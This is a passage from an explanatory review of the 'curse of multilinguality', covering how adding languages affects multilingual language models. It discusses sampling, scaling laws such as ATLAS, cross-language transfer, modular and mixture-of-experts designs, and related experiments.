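| 0 | 1 to 1 | 3,270 | Equal shares |

The token counts probably exaggerate the contrast, because they appear to count words between spaces, and Lao doesn't normally put spaces between words. By file size the ratio is about 500 to 1, which the rule reduces to between 6 and 7 to 1, with each Lao text coming up about 78 times as often. But file size understates the contrast, because Lao letters, like Bengali ones, take up more bytes. The true figures are probably in between.

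As α rises, the model gets better at English and French and worse at Swahili and Urdu. Conneau and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall accuracy. *mT5* (2020), which describes another model trained on about 100 languages with the same α, calls the choice of α a zero-sum game. A model can memorise the few texts in a small language if they are repeated too often, and much of a large language's text goes unused if the model trains on that language too little.

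The gains and losses are not always equal, though. In translation from English, Arivazhagan and colleagues found that replacing no adjustment with the equivalent of α = 0.2 raised the average score of the 25 smallest languages from 6.2 to 12.8 BLEU, while the average for the 25 largest fell by only 0.6 points. Giving the languages almost equal shares lowered the average for the largest by another 0.8 points and raised the average for the smallest by only 0.1.

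The best sampling setting also depends on model size. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports a clear trade-off between large and small languages in small models. In larger models, sampling closer to the natural proportions usually reduced interference in large languages without harming small languages.

### Comparisons with single-language models

The decline from 7 to 100 languages raises the question of whether a separate model for each language would always be better. To test this, Conneau and colleagues trained a BERT model, which has the same kind of network as the multilingual model, on Common Crawl text for each of the seven languages. They compared these with a single model trained on all seven. The table gives XNLI accuracy for four of the languages and the average of all seven.

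| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven single-language models | 86.7% | 79.5% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 77.5% |
| 7-language model, labelled examples in English only | 85.7% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
| 7-language model, labelled examples in all seven languages | 87.2% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 80.0% |

With English examples only, the shared model was slightly worse on average than the single-language models, though it was better in Swahili and Urdu. With machine-translated examples in all seven languages, it beat them in every language.

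Neither comparison is quite even. A Swahili-only model has to learn the task from Swahili examples, so the first comparison puts the shared model at a disadvantage outside English. In the second, the shared model trains on seven versions of the training set, while a single-language model can use only one. But being able to use all seven is also a real advantage of a shared model, since a Swahili-only model could do little with German examples.

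The full XLM-R, with 100 languages and 550 million parameters, came close to the best English-only models. On GLUE, a set of English tests, it averaged 91.8, compared with 92.8 for RoBERTa, an English model with 355 million parameters. The two networks have the same depth and width, and nearly all of XLM-R's extra parameters come from its larger vocabulary.

Goyal, Du and colleagues later enlarged XLM-R to 10.7 billion parameters in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021). The new model averaged 93.2 on five of the GLUE tests, compared with 92.9 for the English model RoBERTa. But it was about 30 times as large as RoBERTa, so this doesn't show that learning other languages had no effect on its English performance. They concede that an English model of equal size might do better.

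All these scores are now out of date. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained *mmBERT* on more than 1,800 languages. They lowered α in stages from 0.7 to 0.3 during training and added most of the small languages only at the end. The model scored 77.1% on XNLI, compared with 74.6% for the smaller version of XLM-R in the same tests. On GLUE, it scored 86.3, while a comparable English-only model scored 87.4.

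### Causes the experiment could not separate

When Conneau and colleagues added languages in the main experiment, each language had a smaller share of the network's capacity and vocabulary. It probably also got less training, because each new language took some of the samples. Their vocabulary tests partly isolate one of these causes, but no test isolates the amount of training.

The amount of training each language received could have fallen a great deal as languages were added. Applying the sampling rule to the file sizes in CC-100 gives English about 23% of the training text in a 7-language model and about 3% in a 100-language one. If both models train for equally long, each of the original seven languages gets about an eighth as much training in the 100-language model. Conneau and colleagues do not report how long they trained the test models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the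 4.1-point drop comes from this reduction.

Conneau et al.'s smaller version of XLM-R, which covers 100 languages, shows no such drop. It has the same 12 layers and 768 units as the 7-language model trained on Common Crawl, and it averages 76.3% on the seven test languages, against 76.2% for that model. Swahili fell from 71.2% to 66.5%, but Chinese and Urdu rose. XLM-R had a vocabulary of 250,000 entries instead of 150,000 and may have trained for longer. Either difference could have hidden a loss of capacity, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the drop to the number of languages alone.

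Recent work faces the same difficulty. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, found a decline in a very small model that corrects informal spelling, but notes that the study's design cannot separate the effects of capacity, training exposure and interference. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, point out that studies of the curse differ in whether total training grows with the number of languages, how they sample the text and which languages they score. These choices can determine the result. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, kept the amount of English fixed and found no harm to English when they increased the number of languages from 25 to 400.

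## How much extra languages cost in later experiments

The 2020 experiment could not show whether the added languages did the harm or whether each language simply got less training. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) removed part of this uncertainty by keeping the text in one target language fixed and adding text in ten other languages. The target language had between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, and the other ten together had between 10 million and 1 billion. They always split the target language into tokens the same way, so vocabulary dilution could not explain the results. They trained over 10,000 models, with target languages drawn from a set of 252.

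Chang and colleagues measured each result by estimating how much text a model trained only on the target language would need to predict that language equally well. For low-resource languages, with 1 million tokens, the best result came from adding 100 million tokens in similar languages. This was equivalent to having 33% more text in the target language for the largest models and 12% more for the smallest. Adding a billion tokens instead gave a smaller gain.

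Adding a billion tokens in other languages made models worse at high-resource languages, which had a billion tokens of their own. It hurt performance as much as removing 63% of the target language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

The largest of these models had only about 45 million parameters, one-twelfth as many as XLM-R. Chang and colleagues concluded that training on very many languages at once may not be best for any of them. They acknowledged that larger models would be less affected, but thought a model with enough capacity for dozens of high-resource languages would be impractically large.

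### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, or average error in predicting text, from its size and training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the curse of multilinguality, they used about 120 of these runs, in which 4 to 50 languages had equal shares of the training text. They fitted this formula to the results:

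L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is the loss due to limited data. A and B are constants, and α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. This α is unrelated to the sampling exponent in the 2020 experiments.

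The exponents φ and ψ describe the effect of adding languages. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 8% through interference. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so the same doubling lowers the data term by about 3% through positive transfer, as the model learns something useful about each language from the others.

It also shows how much larger a model must be to cover more languages without a higher loss. One way to do this is to keep both terms at their old values. With four times as many languages, the developer must then multiply the number of parameters by 4^(φ/α), or about 1.4, but can multiply the tokens per language by 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.68. The table applies these factors to an invented model with 10 languages.

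| | 10 languages | 40 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.4 times |
| Tokens per language | 20 billion | 13.7 billion | 32% fewer |
| Total tokens | 200 billion | 548 billion | 2.74 times |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by total tokens, so the shared model needs about 3.8 times the original compute. Training four separate models with 10 languages each would take four times the original, so sharing one model saves very little compute. The shared model does need less storage, because it has 2.8 billion parameters and the four separate models would have 8 billion in total.

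The example assumes that every language has enough text. The corpus used in *ATLAS* has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili, so a developer would have to repeat the Swahili text about 18 times to reach 13.7 billion. This formula does not account for repeated text becoming less useful with each pass.

Even a developer who needs only one language may do better starting from a multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that continued training from a multilingual one. The models trained from scratch overtook the others only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable only if that model already exists.

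### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language, and compared how much training each needed to reach the same loss in the target language. A score of 0 means both needed the same amount of target-language text, and a negative score means the two-language model needed more. They measured scores directly for pairs among ten languages and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from experiments that used less compute.

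Language pairs that share a script still interfered with each other on average, but less than pairs that do not (an average of −0.23, compared with −0.39). Sharing a language family also helped, but by less. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs the benefit in one direction did not predict the benefit in the other.

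Other experiments suggest that script matters less. Chang and colleagues found that similarity in grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in how much low-resource languages gained, and that adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. The effect of grammar may partly reflect family ties, since related languages tend to have similar grammar. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well until they made up more than half of the training text, above which Russian was slightly better, but using both worked best. A related language or a shared script is useful, but neither seems necessary for transfer.

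### From 25 to 400 languages

Foroutan and colleagues found much less harm from adding languages than *ATLAS* would suggest. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb2 and an English corpus. English always made up 40% of the data, and the rest came from the 25 to 400 languages with the most text. They either kept these languages in their natural proportions or oversampled the smaller ones about as strongly as XLM-R did. The table gives the loss in English.

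| Other languages | Natural proportions | Small languages oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

English loss did not rise when languages were kept in their natural proportions. With oversampling, it rose by 0.032, a perplexity increase of about 3%. Average scores on English benchmarks fell by about one point with oversampling and half a point without, both within the margin of error.

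The other languages followed the same pattern. When the training text kept its natural proportions, their loss stayed about the same as the number of languages grew. With oversampling, it rose by up to about 0.1. Part of this rise came from having less training text in the existing languages, because the total was fixed. Foroutan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the amount of text in those languages held constant, and the rise became smaller but did not disappear.

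Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages does little harm by itself. They think a model can absorb only so much text in any language, and that oversampling adds to the problem by repeating poor-quality text from small languages. Their experiment supports the first claim only indirectly. In natural proportions, the extra 375 languages probably make up a small part of the training text, so the model has little to learn from them and may learn them badly. A stable loss in English therefore does not show that the model can serve 400 languages well. The role of text quality is also uncertain, because the study did not compare clean and noisy text in the same languages.

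Sampling probably explains much of the difference from *ATLAS*, where each new language gets as much training text as English. Model size may explain some of the rest. The worked example implies that α in the *ATLAS* formula is about 0.45, which makes the capacity term more than ten times smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model than in a 10-million-parameter one. A rise of a few per cent in such a small term would be hard to detect.

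### Separate capacity for different languages

If languages compete for parameters, a developer can give each language some of its own. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) does this with a model called X-MOD. All languages share 270 million parameters, and each also has its own module of 7 million. The model uses only the module for the language it is processing, so adding languages does not make it slower.

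Pfeiffer and colleagues compared X-MOD, which gives each language a private module, with ordinary models that had one module for all languages. They trained both kinds on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, with longer training for the larger sets so that the original 13 languages always got the same number of examples. The ordinary models still got worse as languages were added, so less training per language was not the only cause. X-MOD kept its performance, but with 75 languages it stored nearly three times as many parameters as the ordinary model, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of private modules from the benefit of having more parameters.

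X-ELM goes further and trains separate models on different groups of languages. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) started eight copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model and continued training each on two languages. With the same total compute, these models had lower perplexity in all 16 languages than a single model trained on all the languages, with an average of 11.77 compared with 12.68. Some sharing was still useful, since sixteen models trained on one language each did worse than the eight two-language models in every language except Swahili, which the grouping method had paired with Vietnamese.

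X-MOD and X-ELM require developers to assign languages to parameters in advance. A mixture-of-experts model instead learns which of its many sub-networks, called experts, to use for each token. It can store far more parameters than an ordinary model with little extra computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Dag, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether this reduces the harm to performance from adding languages. They trained models with 1 to 32 experts on up to 200 languages and compared the loss in the same 12 languages, with equal training tokens per language.

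| Experts | Rise in loss from 12 to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 experts, the rise in loss was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model. Two repetitions at one model size, with different random starting points, gave reductions of 83% and 66%. The reduction was smaller, between 20% and 62%, on two collections of text from outside the training corpus. On a grammar test, extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12, but on two tests of common-sense reasoning they helped less with 200.

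An average can also hide worse results in individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 to 200 languages and increased the training compute until the average loss in the original 50 was as low as before. This took 1.92 times the compute, but the model did as well as before in only 18 of the 50 languages. Restoring its performance in all 50 took up to 2.32 times the compute.

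These factors are much lower than the 3.8 in the *ATLAS* example, although the number of languages quadrupled in both. The main reason is probably that Dag and colleagues gave the new languages, which have less text, smaller shares of the training. Giving the original languages as many tokens as before took only 1.75 times the compute, so most of the extra compute replaced training that the original languages had lost to the new ones.

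### Testing vocabulary, data and dimensions

Pixel language models read text as images and have no vocabulary, so they can be used to test the role of vocabulary dilution. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages, with the same amount of text and compute per language. On the four languages shared by all the models, performance fell on all five benchmarks between 4 and 16 languages, so vocabulary dilution cannot be the whole explanation.

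A 307-million-parameter model trained on 16 languages did better on every benchmark than the small model trained on 4. Extra capacity can therefore make up for the decline, but the larger model may still decline as languages are added, since Kesen and colleagues did not train a large model on only 4 languages. Adding four languages in Latin script did about as much harm as adding four in new scripts. This is weak evidence about shared scripts, because English was the only one of the original four languages in Latin script.

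Rahbar tested whether the amount of data could explain the decline in an experiment on spelling normalization, such as changing "tmrw" to "tomorrow". The measure was the error reduction rate, which is 1 for perfect output, 0 for leaving the text unchanged and negative if the model introduces more errors than it corrects. Averaged over ten languages, it peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of 40%. When Rahbar capped the total amount of training data, the drop was 52%.

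These percentages are much larger than the change in accuracy, because most words need no correction. In English, the rate fell from 0.384 to 0.088. If about 7.6% of the test words needed changing, as in the training text, accuracy fell only from about 95% to 93%. Spanish and Italian always scored worse than leaving the text unchanged, but they improved with more partners. Rahbar left them out of the average, but including them gives a similar drop of 45%.

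Even with the cap, each language could still have had too little training. The cap gives each language less data as the number of languages grows, which may be why the drop was larger. Without the cap, the limit on training steps still allowed about 58 passes over the English data alone, but only about seven over the data for all twelve languages.

Bafna and colleagues used mathematics to study how many dimensions an embedding space needs to hold many languages. A text's embedding is a list of numbers, one for each dimension. They required the space to keep the same pattern of similarities between meanings in every language, to put translations closer together than texts with different meanings, and to keep all points distinguishable.

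Their proof starts with a vector z for each meaning, of length 1, and appends a vector u for each language, of length r. After rescaling, the similarity between meaning c in language ℓ and meaning d in language m is:

(z_c·z_d + u_ℓ·u_m) / (1 + r²)

Within one language, the second term in the numerator is always r², so the order of similarities between meanings does not change. Across languages, translations stay closest if the language vectors are similar enough. The number of such vectors that can fit in a space and still be distinguishable grows exponentially with its dimensions, so the number of extra dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 are enough for 7,000 languages, and the smaller version of XLM-R has 768 dimensions in total.

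The proof shows that a suitable space exists, but not that training will find it. It counts only dimensions, not the parameters a model needs to turn sentences in 7,000 languages into the right vectors. It also assumes that every language expresses the same set of meanings, and it applies most directly to search, not to writing text. In a small experiment with up to 100 languages, Bafna and colleagues found that the embeddings got worse on all measures in four of eight set-ups. The other four mostly maintained the amount of training in the tested languages.

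### Predicting the cost in larger models

The largest model in *ATLAS* has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the other controlled experiments with ordinary models has 3 billion. Foroutan and colleagues describe their models as far below the scale of frontier models, the most capable systems available. The harm from adding languages usually shrank as models grew, so frontier models probably lose less from each added language, but none of these experiments measured how much.

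Scaling laws can make large errors when applied to models larger than those they were fitted to. Dag and colleagues tested theirs on a model with 1.15 billion active parameters (those used for each token), about twice as many as the largest model they had used to fit it. They also trained this model on more than twice as much text. The typical error in predicted loss was 0.173, compared with 0.033 in their earlier tests. The larger error is more than twice the 0.0796 rise in loss they had measured when an ordinary model went from 12 to 200 languages.
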